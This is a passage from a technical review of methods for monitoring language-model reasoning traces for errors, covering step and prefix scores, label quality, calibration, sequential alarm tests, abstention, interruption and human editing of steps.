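In the top row, there is strong evidence of a new error but the prefix score has not risen, so the penalty is high. Multiplying by the squared step score makes the penalty in the middle row negligible, which keeps weak, noisy evidence from pulling the prefix score up. The bottom row has no penalty because a sound step can follow an unresolved error, as the subtraction in the Hubble trace follows the wrong date. The synchronisation term can only push the prefix score up, so any pressure to lower it after a correction has to come from the anchor term.

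### Labels written with the answer in hand

The questions came from MuSiQue, where each answer requires linking several facts, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, so the results cover factual and logical reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters wrote about 202,000 steps in total.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the labels, first judging whether each final answer meant the same as the reference answer. With that judgment available, it then labelled every step of the trace twice, once for the step alone and once for the prefix. If the answer was wrong, the instructions required it to find the turning point and label the final prefix "wrong". If the answer was right, it had to check whether the trace had corrected itself.

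The researchers then discarded traces with inconsistent labels. They removed traces whose last prefix label did not match the correctness of the answer. They also removed traces in which the prefix label changed after five or more steps from "wrong" to "sound" at a faulty step, or from "sound" to "wrong" at a step without an error. Of 3,400 Llama traces, about 2,500 remained after all the filtering. Human experts then reviewed 5% of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96% of the labels.

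These rules tidy the data, but they also affect what the prefix score means. For example, a Hubble trace could give the launch year as 1992 and then compute 2025 − 1992 = 35, making two errors that cancel out. The answer is right, so the last prefix label has to be "sound", although both steps are wrong. The filter would keep the trace because the prefix had been wrong for only one step before the label changed. At the last step, the prefix score is therefore trained to predict whether the answer is right, which can differ from whether the reasoning is right. The discarded traces may also be the hardest to judge, and a live monitor cannot skip those.

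### Results on the three models

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step score, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Prefix score over all steps, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Prefix score at the last step, AUROC | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy of the final verdict | 78.0% | 76.1% | 87.5% |
| Share of final answers that were wrong | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |
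| Accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict | 73.5% | 66.6% | 51.7% |

Lu and colleagues summarise their results as over 87% accuracy for both scores and correct identification of 78% of traces. The 87% corresponds to the AUROC figures. On Llama, accuracy was 80.4% for the step score and 79.4% for the prefix score.

The 78% is the final verdict on Llama, and the last row of the table puts it in perspective. Llama answered 73.5% of the questions wrongly, so a "monitor" that ignored the trace and always reported a wrong answer would be right 73.5% of the time. The detector improves on that by less than five points. On Qwen the gain is about ten points. On the DeepSeek model, where right and wrong answers were almost equally common, the detector reached 87.5% against about 52%, a large gain. (The comparison assumes that the test traces had the same share of wrong answers as the data as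 a whole.)

Pairing two scores contributed little to the gain on DeepSeek, where a prefix probe that used the plain average over the whole trace reached 87.4%. The design made its clearest difference on Llama, where it raised the last-step AUROC from 0.61 to 0.73 but hardly changed accuracy.

Llama's prefix score has an AUROC of 0.87 over all steps but only 0.73 at the last step. This is probably because few traces have gone wrong by step two, while many have by step twenty, so a detector can raise its AUROC over all steps by giving later steps higher scores. That advantage disappears at the last step, where the detector has to distinguish good traces from bad ones. The last-step AUROC is therefore the relevant one for a reviewer deciding whether to accept an answer.

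### Warnings arrive late

A live score is most useful early, before the model builds many more steps on a mistake and the reviewer reads them. Lu and colleagues divided the Llama traces into thirds and tested the step score in each, with a threshold of 0.5. Recall rose from between 0.31 and 0.34 in the first third, where the monitor missed about two in three errors, to above 0.80 in the last. They report that precision stayed at about 0.75 throughout, but this is inconsistent with their F1 for the first third. Precision of 0.74 and recall of 0.33 would give an F1 of about 0.46, and the reported F1 was below 0.35. Early flags may therefore be less precise than stated.

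AUROC moved in the opposite direction, from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last. Early errors tended to score higher than early sound steps, but most still scored below 0.5. A lower threshold for early steps would catch more errors, but precision could fall quickly because errors are rare among those steps.

Other work also finds that the later part of a trace is more informative. In *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), hallucination detectors for reasoning models did worse without the latest 70% of steps than without the earliest 70%. However, late steps may help simply because they often state the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with two separate edits to the traces. One replaced the final answer with the correct one, and the other deleted the steps that announce an answer. Neither edit changed the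 reasoning, so a detector that evaluates reasoning should perform about as well as before. Across four benchmarks and five models, the performance of several detectors changed substantially.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested detectors that compare ten sampled texts, not probes on hidden states, so their result doesn't show that the prefix score has this weakness. It is still worth checking, because the label at the last step is whether the answer is correct, the anchor loss gives that step extra weight, and recall is highest near the end. A simple test would be to delete the steps that announce the answer and score the traces again.

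### What a reviewer could read from the curves

Lu and colleagues plot both scores for four traces, each with a different history.

| Trace | Step score | Prefix score |
|---|---|---|
| An error, then a correction | Rises at the error and drops soon after the correction | Rises, then returns to a low level only after several sound steps |
| Sound throughout | Shows small spikes | Stays low |
| An error that persists | Detects the error | Remains high |
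| An error and a failed correction | Fluctuates and sometimes drops | Stays high for a long period |

A spike in the step score shows the reviewer which step to check. If the prefix score stays low, the spike may be noise or a slip that the rest of the reasoning does not depend on. If the prefix score also rises, the reviewer should read that step before going on. A plateau, where the prefix score stays high while the step score falls, suggests that the current steps may be valid in themselves but rest on something false. The reviewer should then go back to the point where the prefix score rose. In the Hubble trace, the reviewer would go back from the subtraction to the date.

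A slow recovery is harder to interpret. The model may have corrected one mistake but not its consequences, or the monitor may just be slow. Lu and colleagues present the score's quick rise and gradual fall as a feature of how hallucination behaves in long reasoning. Some of this asymmetry may come from the training, because the synchronisation term only pushes the prefix score up. In the corrected trace that they print in full, the prefix label changes back to "sound" in a single step but the score takes much longer to fall, so the slow decline there is an error when measured against the label.

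In that trace, the model is asked when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identifies Descartes within the first 15 steps. It then drifts into where he was born, asserts that he is commonly known to have been born in the Netherlands, and invents a town called "Herveyn". It returns to the question at step 22 and goes on to give the correct dates, 1596 to 1650. The prefix score rises from 0.216 at step 14 to 0.463 at step 15, where the confusion begins, and to 0.77 at step 16. It reaches 0.88 by step 21 and then declines to 0.71 at the end.

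The rise in the score is useful because it occurs at a false statement that a reviewer can check, but the final score is not useful. The researchers describe the trace as a successful self-correction, yet a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the correct answer as wrong. The curve also doesn't show that the false statements concern a birthplace that nobody asked about. The reviewer has to read the steps to see that the answer doesn't depend on those statements.

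### Eight measures of movement

AUROC treats every step as a separate item, so it cannot distinguish a monitor that responds at once from one that responds five steps late. Lu and colleagues define eight more measures, all based on the prefix score, its labels and a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the value of each measure for the Descartes trace, calculated from the printed scores.

| Measure | Definition | Descartes trace |
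|---|---|---|
| Snap magnitude | Rise in the score at the first step with a "wrong" prefix label | 0.25 |
| Detection lag | Number of steps from there until the score exceeds 0.5 | 1 |
| Immediate capture rate | Share of flawed traces with a lag of zero | Does not count as captured |
| Brake strength | Fall in the score at the step where the label returns to "sound" | 0.01 |
| Lingering time | Consecutive steps above 0.5 from that step onwards | 8 |
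| Healed within 3 | Whether the score drops below 0.5 in the first three steps of the recovery | No |
| Recovery score | 1 minus the average score on sound steps after the first error | 0.21 |
| False-positive length | Average length of a run of sound steps scored above 0.5 | 8 |

If a monitor never responds to an error, its detection lag is the number of steps left in the trace. Improving one measure can worsen another. A monitor whose score never rose above 0.5 would have no false positives and no lingering time, but the worst possible lag. One whose score jumped to 1 at the slightest sign of an error would do well on lag but badly on recovery.

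The scores for the Descartes trace are reasonably good on the measures of response to an error and bad on every measure of recovery, but one trace can't establish the general pattern. For the full data, the researchers plot the eight measures for Llama and Qwen, rescaled from 0 to 100, and report that their method performs well on all of them. The plain average over the trace did much worse, although its AUROC over all steps was nearly as high. This is good evidence that AUROC misses differences in timing. But a reviewer can't tell from a rescaled plot how many steps late a typical warning comes, and there is no plot for the DeepSeek model.

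### A disputed early warning

In the other trace printed in full, the model works on a logic puzzle about the finishing order of five golfers. Lu and colleagues present it as a case where the prefix score gave an early warning. At step 12 the model writes that Ana finishing below Mya is inconsistent with Mya finishing second-to-last, and the prefix score rises from 0.24 to 0.52. It reaches 0.57 at the next step and then settles at about 0.45. At step 24 the trace starts to contradict itself and the score jumps to 0.69. From step 30 the score stays above 0.80 while the model assigns Ana one position after another.

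The statement at step 12 is false, because Ana can be fifth if Mya is fourth. The researchers call it a critical error in their commentary. But the dataset labels both the steps and the prefixes as sound until step 24, so the warning at step 12 counts as a false alarm. The monitor probably responded to a real mistake, and the label is wrong.

The final label is wrong too. The reference answer is that Dan finished second-to-last, but the model correctly answered that Mya did, which is given directly in one of the printed clues. Claude was told whether the answer matched the reference before it labelled the trace, so the mistaken reference also determined the last prefix label. The reasoning is incoherent, so a reviewer who saw a score of 0.85 at the end would be right to distrust it, but rejecting the answer would be a mistake.

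### Whether 0.7 means 70%

The step and prefix scores are defined as probabilities, but Lu and colleagues do not report whether these are calibrated, so a reviewer has no basis for reading a prefix score of 0.71 as a 71% chance that the reasoning has gone wrong. Cross-entropy on its own encourages calibrated scores, but the synchronisation term pushes scores up regardless of the labels, so the prefix scores could well be too high. The researchers also report no test with reviewers. They base their claim that the curves are interpretable on their own reading of a few examples whose labels they already knew.

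Step scores can be calibrated. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model judge reads the solution so far and gives a probability that the current step is correct. On ProcessBench, adjusting these scores with 100 labelled examples reduced expected calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011. This metric groups items with similar scores and averages the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. One adjustment also transferred to other domains, except code. A team running a prefix score could try the same correction with a small labelled sample of its own traces.

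Raw token probabilities are a poor substitute for a monitor's scores. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, turned the average token probability of each step into a confidence that the final answer would be right. Over 300 school arithmetic problems, the calibration error was 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth. The trend over the eight steps was not statistically significant, but confidence showed no sign of becoming more reliable as the model approached its answer.

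### The largest drop in confidence

A simpler way to follow a trace is to look for a sudden loss of confidence. *Mind the Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives each step a level of evidence based on the model's own confidence, and scores the trace by its largest fall between consecutive steps:

largest drop = maximum over t of (evidenceₜ₋₁ − evidenceₜ)

Suppose one trace has evidence levels of 0.75 at all five steps, and another has 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.85 and 0.8. Both average 0.75, so a detector that averages over the trace gives them the same score. The largest drop between consecutive steps is zero in the first trace and 0.6 in the second, where it occurs at step three. The first trace might come from a hard problem that the model solved correctly with mild uncertainty throughout, which is one of the cases that averaging tends to misclassify.

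The method needs no training, and it could run live, since a monitor can update the largest drop after every step. The evidence is easy to explain to a reviewer, because it shows that the model was much less sure at one step than at the step before. But the largest drop so far can never shrink, so unlike a prefix score it cannot reflect a later correction. The method would also miss a falsehood stated with full confidence, as the uncertainty-based detectors in Kim and colleagues' tests often did.

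On two mathematics benchmarks and ProcessBench, the largest drop was better than whole-trace averages at selecting which answers to withhold. This tests how well the drop ranks traces, so it is only indirect evidence that the drop falls on the faulty step.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, tested whether the change in average token entropy from one step to the next could separate sound steps from first errors in ProcessBench solutions. Across five models with between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The shape of the whole curve was more informative, with entropy falling further and ending lower in sound solutions than in flawed ones. The result does not refute *Mind the Gap*, which uses only the most extreme change in each trace and may measure evidence differently. The five models were also reading existing solutions,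 and a model's uncertainty may reveal more about text it is writing itself. Still, a reviewer should not assume that every dip in a confidence curve marks an error.

Zhao also found that the shape of the curve predicts a right answer better than the size of the change does. After each step of a solution, Zhao had the model complete the problem five times and calculated the entropy of the five answers, which is zero if they all agree. Zhao called a trace monotone if this entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next. With Qwen2.5-7B on the 300 arithmetic problems, 68.8% of monotone traces reached the right answer, against 46.8% of the others. On 500 competition problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. The total fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict whether the answer was right, partly because some traces converged quickly on a wrong one.

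A rise in this entropy after a step means the model became less settled on an answer. It is only a rough sign of a wrong answer, since nearly half of the arithmetic traces with a rise were correct and nearly a third of those without one were wrong. The extra completions use about 1,500 tokens per question, and the method works best when answers are short enough to compare, such as numbers.

### The path of the hidden states

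Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for sudden movement in a model's hidden states. They average the hidden states within each step of a reasoning trace and treat the resulting sequence of points as a path. They hypothesize that sound reasoning moves in regular ways from one point to the next, and that the first error makes the path jump.

The points have thousands of dimensions, most of which reflect the topic or style of the text. The researchers therefore project them onto 16 directions in which first errors differ strongly from correct steps and correct steps differ little from one another. They describe each step by its position z, its movement since the previous step, and the change in that movement:

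φₜ = [zₜ, zₜ − zₜ₋₁, zₜ − 2zₜ₋₁ + zₜ₋₂]

The score is the optimal transport cost of moving φₜ to the cloud of values found at correct steps. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Because φₜ is a single point, the cost in the simplest version is the squared distance from φₜ to the centre of the cloud, plus a constant for the cloud's spread.

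In a one-dimensional example, four steps have positions 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, and the cloud has its centre at (1.1, 0.1, 0) and a spread of 0.1. For the third step, φ is (1.2, 0.1, 0), and the cost is 0.1² + 0.1 = 0.11. For the fourth, φ is (4.0, 2.8, 2.7), and the cost is 2.9² + 2.7² + 2.7² + 0.1, or about 23.

In the projected space, 83.9% of first errors lay more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of the steps after an error. The hidden states often moved back towards normal after the mistake. A monitor based on this distance would show a reviewer a spike at the error that then faded, even if every later step depended on the error. This is a good reason to train a separate prefix score.

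A new trace is hard to score because the method centres each trace on its own correct steps, so it has to know which steps are correct before it can score any of them. Alvarez and Baheri call this version the teacher and describe it as a diagnostic tool, not a detector. They train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's scores from the hidden states alone.

| Method, on ProcessBench | AUROC over steps | Accuracy in finding the first error |
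|---|---|---|
| Teacher, which needs the labels | 0.91 | 68.7% |
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 46.3% |

The student ranks steps better than token entropy does, but it is worse at locating the first error. It can't run in real time because it reads the trace in both directions, which requires the finished text. A version that read only forwards could run live, but it would have less information.

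The student also depends heavily on its training data. Its AUROC was about 0.94 when it was trained and tested on the same model, but between 0.33 and 0.59 when it was tested on a different one. A value below 0.5 means that it tended to rank sound steps as more suspicious than faulty ones. On PRM800K, a set of human-labelled mathematics solutions, its AUROC was 0.998 when the training data included that set and 0.51 when it did not. The teacher transferred well between models, so the jump at the first error seems to exist in all three models tested, but extracting it without the labels remains unsolved. Alvarez and Baheri add that no geometric method is guaranteed to find an error whose hidden states look like those of correct reasoning.

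## From a score to an alarm, and from an alarm to an action

Few reviewers can watch a curve for every trace, so a monitor needs a rule for when to alert them. The obvious rule is to raise an alarm the first time a score crosses a threshold. Suppose 5% of sound steps cross the threshold. A sound trace avoids a false alarm only if none of its steps cross it. If steps are independent, the chance of that over 30 steps is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the monitor raises a false alarm on about 79% of sound traces of that length.

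Neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, so the real figure would probably be lower than 79%, though still well above 5%. With a stricter threshold that only 0.17% of sound steps crossed, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 independent steps would be back at 5%. But the team would need to know the length of the trace in advance, and the monitor would miss more errors.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measures this effect in a related task, monitoring an automated evaluation system for changes over time. A standard statistical test, repeated as data arrived, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A test designed for repeated checks did so on 3%.

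### A test that allows a check at every step

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply this kind of test, called a sequential test, to the steps of a language model's work. Their method takes the scores from any step-by-step detector and limits the share of successful traces that ever set off an alarm. After each step, it compares how likely the scores so far would be if the final answer were going to be wrong with how likely they would be if it were going to be right:

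Mₜ = p(scores 1 to t | wrong answer) / p(scores 1 to t | right answer)

This ratio starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a step ratio. A step ratio of 3 means the latest score, given the earlier ones, is three times as likely in a trace that will fail as in one that will succeed. The alarm sounds when the overall ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the team will accept. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

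| Step | Step ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 28.8 |

The third score is slightly more typical of success, so the product falls. The product first passes 20 at the fifth step, although no single step's ratio is above 4.

The threshold of 1/α comes from Ville's inequality (1939), which is easiest to understand in terms of gambling. On a trace that will succeed, the running product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games. The gambler's average holding stays at one coin, so the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than one coin on average, and the games would not be fair. The limit holds for any number of games, so a monitor can check after every step without knowing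 how long the trace will be. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process.

### Setting the threshold from past traces

Ville's inequality applies to exact ratios, and nobody knows the exact distributions of scores in failing and successful traces. E-valuator estimates the ratios from a calibration set, which is a collection of past traces with known outcomes. Half of the set trains a simple classifier for each step number, which predicts from the scores so far whether the answer will be right. If g is the predicted probability of a right answer and π is the share of right answers in the calibration set, the estimate is:

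Mₜ ≈ (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Suppose nine in ten past traces succeeded, and the classifier gives the current one an even chance of succeeding. The estimate is 1 × 9 = 9, because an even chance is much worse than usual for this model.

An error in these estimates can break the 1/α guarantee, so E-valuator sets its threshold from data instead of using 20. It records the highest value the running product reached in each successful trace in the other half of the calibration set, then chooses a threshold that few of these values exceed, with a margin for sample size. With the settings in the experiments, a 5% target needs at least 116 successful traces in this half. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred calibration traces in total were enough for good results.

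This procedure is still needed when scores are calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example, restated here for 100,000 traces. A score correctly gives 99,000 of them a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the chance is 1% or less, so it flags every trace in the large group. In that group 495 traces succeed, and in the small group 500 do. The monitor therefore flags 495 of the 995 successful traces, a false-alarm rate of about 50%, even though every probability was accurate.

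### How well the alarms work

The researchers tested E-valuator on Claude Sonnet 4 and two tool-using agents working through six datasets of mathematics and question answering. The underlying detectors were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, but E-valuator kept the false alarm rate below the target on all six datasets. The table shows results for a 40% target on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts to answer.

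| Rule for raising an alarm | Wrong traces caught | False alarms on right traces |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score falls below α | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio passes 1/α (lower at the last step) | 84% | 41% |
| Raw score passes a threshold set from past traces | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

A 40% target is much looser than most reviewers would accept, and a stricter one would catch fewer wrong traces. On competition mathematics, many of E-valuator's alarms came after the first step. An alarm that early probably reflects the question's difficulty at least as much as a mistake in the step.

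A simpler rule may do about as well. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied a single threshold, chosen from past traces, to the raw score. They compared it with E-valuator on mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The single threshold caught a similar share of wrong solutions, and did so earlier, after about half of the steps. The version of E-valuator that relies on 1/α exceeded its target false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% on Mistral, which can happen when the ratios are only estimates.

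This conflicts with the HotpotQA results, where a threshold on the raw score caught less than half as many wrong traces as E-valuator. The quality of the scores may explain the difference. Schirmer and colleagues used a newer process reward model than the one Sadhuka and colleagues used for mathematics, and a stronger score leaves less for the ratio to add. The speed comparison also has a weakness. It averages only over the wrong traces each monitor caught, so a monitor that missed the slow, difficult cases would look faster.

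In another test on Mistral, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions with the process reward model's scores, but only about half with Mistral's token probabilities.

### An alarm without calibration data

Past traces are useful only if new ones resemble them, and a team with a new model may have none. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, avoid calibration by testing a different claim. Their method decides when a model should stop reasoning. At each paragraph break it makes the model give an answer, and it measures stability by how many times in a row that answer has stayed the same. It then keeps two running products, one for committing to the current answer and one for giving up on the question. Each follows the same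 rule:

new value = old value × (1 + stake × evidence)

The evidence for giving up is +1 when stability falls, −1 when it rises and 0 when it stays the same. The stake is between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier evidence. If α is 0.1, the method gives up when the product reaches 10. If stability falls at every break, the first fall only sets the stake and each later fall multiplies the product by 1.5, so the product passes 10 at the seventh fall. The evidence for committing is the amount by which stability exceeds its slow-moving average.

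On four mathematics benchmarks and three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the method was more accurate than calibrated stopping rules at most token budgets. With half the usual tokens, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 44% for the best calibrated rule and 73% for full reasoning. However, checking the forced answers all the way through a trace increases its token count by 45% to 85%.

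α is hard for a reviewer to interpret. Through Ville's inequality, it limits how often the method stops when stability has no upward or downward trend, but not how often the answer is wrong. At α = 0.1, the method committed to a wrong answer in about 26% of all traces where full reasoning would have reached the right one. At α = 0.01, the share was about 13% of all traces. Among only the traces that full reasoning would have got right, the shares were 36% and 19%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend a further calibration step for anyone who needs a limit on wrong answers.

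Even the narrower guarantee is weak in practice, because stability normally rises as a model settles on an answer. Lee and colleagues derive a looser limit for that case, which is α multiplied by a constant they estimate from the data. For committing, the constant was between 158 and 1,118, so even at α = 0.01 the limit is above 1 and doesn't constrain the probability.

Like other measures of uncertainty, stability can miss confident errors. A model that consistently gives the wrong launch year for Hubble, 1992, would answer 33 at every break, and the method would count each repetition as evidence for committing to that answer.

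### How many alarms are right

Even with a limit on false alarms, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common errors are, as it does for flags on steps. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of correct traces, as its limit allows, and catches 80% of wrong ones. Among 1,000 traces, 50 of them wrong, it raises 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half of its alarms are right. The next table keeps both rates and changes only the number of wrong traces.

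| Wrong traces per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 50 | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 740 | 592 | 13 | 98% |

The last two rows match the error rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B in Schirmer and colleagues' test. The same alarm deserves much more trust on Mistral-7B, the weaker model.

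The same conversion works for E-valuator's running product. Multiplying it by the usual odds of a wrong answer gives the odds that this trace will end in one. In the worked example the product was 28.8. If 5% of answers are usually wrong, the odds are 28.8 × 0.05/0.95, or about 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance. If half are usually wrong, the chance is 97%. These figures assume that the ratios multiplied to get the product are accurate.

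An alarm should therefore show its false-alarm rate, the assumed share of wrong answers, and the steps that moved the score most. For the worked example, the message could read: "This answer has about a 60% chance of being wrong, if 5% of answers to such questions are wrong. The monitor raises an alarm on at most 5% of sound traces. Steps 4 and 5 raised the score most." Those two steps multiplied the product by 12, so the reviewer should read them first.

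The team would have to estimate the 5% rate of wrong answers by auditing a sample of recent traces, and update it when the model or the questions change. The pointer to steps 4 and 5 is also less reliable than the alarm. E-valuator learns from whether final answers are correct, and its guarantee covers whole traces, so a jump at step 5 does not prove that the error is there. Each step number also has its own classifier, so part of a jump may come from the change of classifier.

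### Answering "I don't know"

After an alarm, a system can stop the model, ask a stronger checker, start again or call a person. The simplest automatic response is to stop and abstain. Obeso and colleagues tested this with their entity probe on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the model and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know".

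For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and correct answers fell from about 212 to 96.

| Per 1,000 questions | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

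The monitor removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. About 80% of its interventions were justified, but mainly because the model was wrong so often. If the model were usually right, most interventions would be mistakes at the same false-alarm rate. The rule also checks a fixed threshold at every token, so the problem of repeated checks is severe.

Abstaining does not make the remaining answers reliable. Qwen-2.5-7B attempted 79.4% of the questions without the monitor and 11.2% with it, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 5.5% to 11.3%. When a reviewer can check an answer, showing it with its flag may be better than hiding it.

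### Interrupting a model that might recover

Stopping at the first flag makes sense only if the model would otherwise have carried the error through to its answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) measures how often models recover when their reasoning is altered. The researchers tested nine open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, starting from traces that led to right answers on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the reasoning there. Some changes were harmful, such as a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and others were irrelevant text or harmless rewording. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times, and it counted as recovered if at least five continuations reached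 the right answer.

Most models recovered almost every time, whatever the change. Early changes did more damage than late ones. The smallest model was the weakest, recovering in 65% of cases when the change came 30% of the way through, compared with 99% for QwQ-32B, one of the two largest models. When QwQ-32B continued the small model's altered traces, 97% recovered. A stronger model may therefore be able to correct a flagged trace without starting over.

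Recovery makes traces longer. After a wrong step, they grew by 9% to 32% on average in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a harmless addition, so the error was not the cause. Restarting halfway through discards half the trace, which is more text than recovery usually added. Recovery is least reliable near the beginning, where a restart also discards little, so restarting makes the most sense after an early flag.

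When a model often recovers from its mistakes, interrupting at the first flag stops many traces that would have reached a right answer. Suppose a monitor flags 100 traces, and 60 of them contain real mistakes. If the model would recover from 48 of those, and the 40 falsely flagged traces would also end correctly, interrupting all 100 would stop 88 traces that would have ended correctly and 12 that would not.

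Results in real use could be less favourable. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so their results do not cover questions at the edge of a model's ability, where a monitor is most useful. The wrong steps also came from a different model, and a model may detect another model's mistake more easily than one that follows from something it has learned incorrectly. If it has learned that Hubble launched in 1992, it has no basis for flagging a step that gives that date.

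The models' expressions of doubt suggest how long a monitor should wait before interrupting. After a change, the models often wrote sentences such as "Wait, that's not quite right". Doubt normally appears in about 15% of sentences, but this share rose sharply after harmful or irrelevant changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. A monitor could therefore flag a step at once but wait about five sentences before interrupting, to see whether the model corrects itself. If a step triggers something irreversible, such as sending a message or deleting a file, the monitor should interrupt before it happens.

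Even after the wait, a rule based on Lu and colleagues' prefix score would have interrupted the Descartes trace, which ended in the right answer. E-valuator is better placed to avoid such interruptions because it learns from final answers. If models usually recover from a certain pattern of low scores, that pattern will also be common in successful traces and will barely raise the running product.

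The researchers also tried inserting the word "Wait" after each change, which is a much milder action than stopping the model. On logic problems, this raised recovery by about 20 percentage points when the change, made early in the trace, was the start of an unrelated train of thought. When the change was a wrong step, it raised recovery by less than one point, partly because most models already recovered from wrong steps.

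Repeated regeneration can eventually let a wrong answer past the monitor. Suppose a system starts again after every alarm and shows the reviewer the first trace without one. If the model always gets a question wrong and the monitor catches 80% of wrong traces, the first attempt gets through 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong answer gets through within five attempts is 67%. The reviewer should at least see how many attempts the system discarded.

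### Letting a person edit a step

A person can also correct the faulty step. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that displays a reasoning trace as a graph with one node per step. A user can prune a step, which also deletes everything that follows from it, or graft a new step onto a sound one. The model then continues from the remaining steps and any step the user added.

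In one session, the question was how many legs were on a farm after the farmer sold some cows and bought some chickens. The model correctly counted 98 animal legs, then added two for the farmer. The user pruned that step and had the right answer in under 15 seconds.

The researchers randomly assigned 24 participants with a background in computer science or a related field to Vis-CoT or to a control condition. Participants in the control condition could read the trace but could only accept the answer or regenerate the whole solution. The model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is now several generations old.

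| | Standard trace | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, accuracy | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions with hidden steps, accuracy | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning tasks, accuracy | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| Average time per task | 410.5 seconds | 285.2 seconds |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Participants made an average of 2.1 changes per task. The gains are large, but Pather and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not report how many people were in each group. The tasks were also easy enough for many participants to solve alone, and no group worked without the model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people supplying the answer themselves, and that part would not carry over to problems they could not solve.

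The study also did not test alarms. Vis-CoT can show the model's average token probability for each step, but users had to find the errors themselves, which Pather and colleagues name as a limitation. The results suggest that editing helps people who have already found a mistake. A monitor would have to help them find it, and a false alarm could lead someone to prune a sound step.

How much a person rewrites may matter too. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased all the reasoning up to a given point without changing its meaning, expressions of doubt fell to about half their usual rate, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The models seem to have continued in the more confident style of the paraphrase and checked themselves less. A reviewer who corrects "1992" to "1990" should probably change only the date and keep the model's expressions of doubt.

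## Reasons attached to a flag: premises, sources and written critiques

When a monitor flags the step "Hubble was launched in 1992", the reviewer has to find out whether the step is wrong, and why. A reason attached to the flag can shorten that work. The reason may be a web page that gives the year as 1990, a list of the earlier steps that the flagged one depends on, a solver's finding that a conclusion does not follow, or a critique by a second language model. The reviewer can check some of these reasons alone but has to trust the monitor for others.

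Chen and colleagues combined the first three in ReasonDiag, the system that their Hubble example illustrates. It uses GPT-5 for most of the reading and shows the results in an interactive display.

### From a trace to a graph of premises

ReasonDiag splits the trace into sentences and labels each one with its role, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, expressing doubt or giving the answer. It then keeps the sentences that contain a checkable claim, such as "Hubble was launched in 1992", and removes those that don't, such as "Let us consider this approach". In the 13 test traces, 1,171 of 2,030 sentences were checkable, so this filter removed about two-fifths of the sentences.

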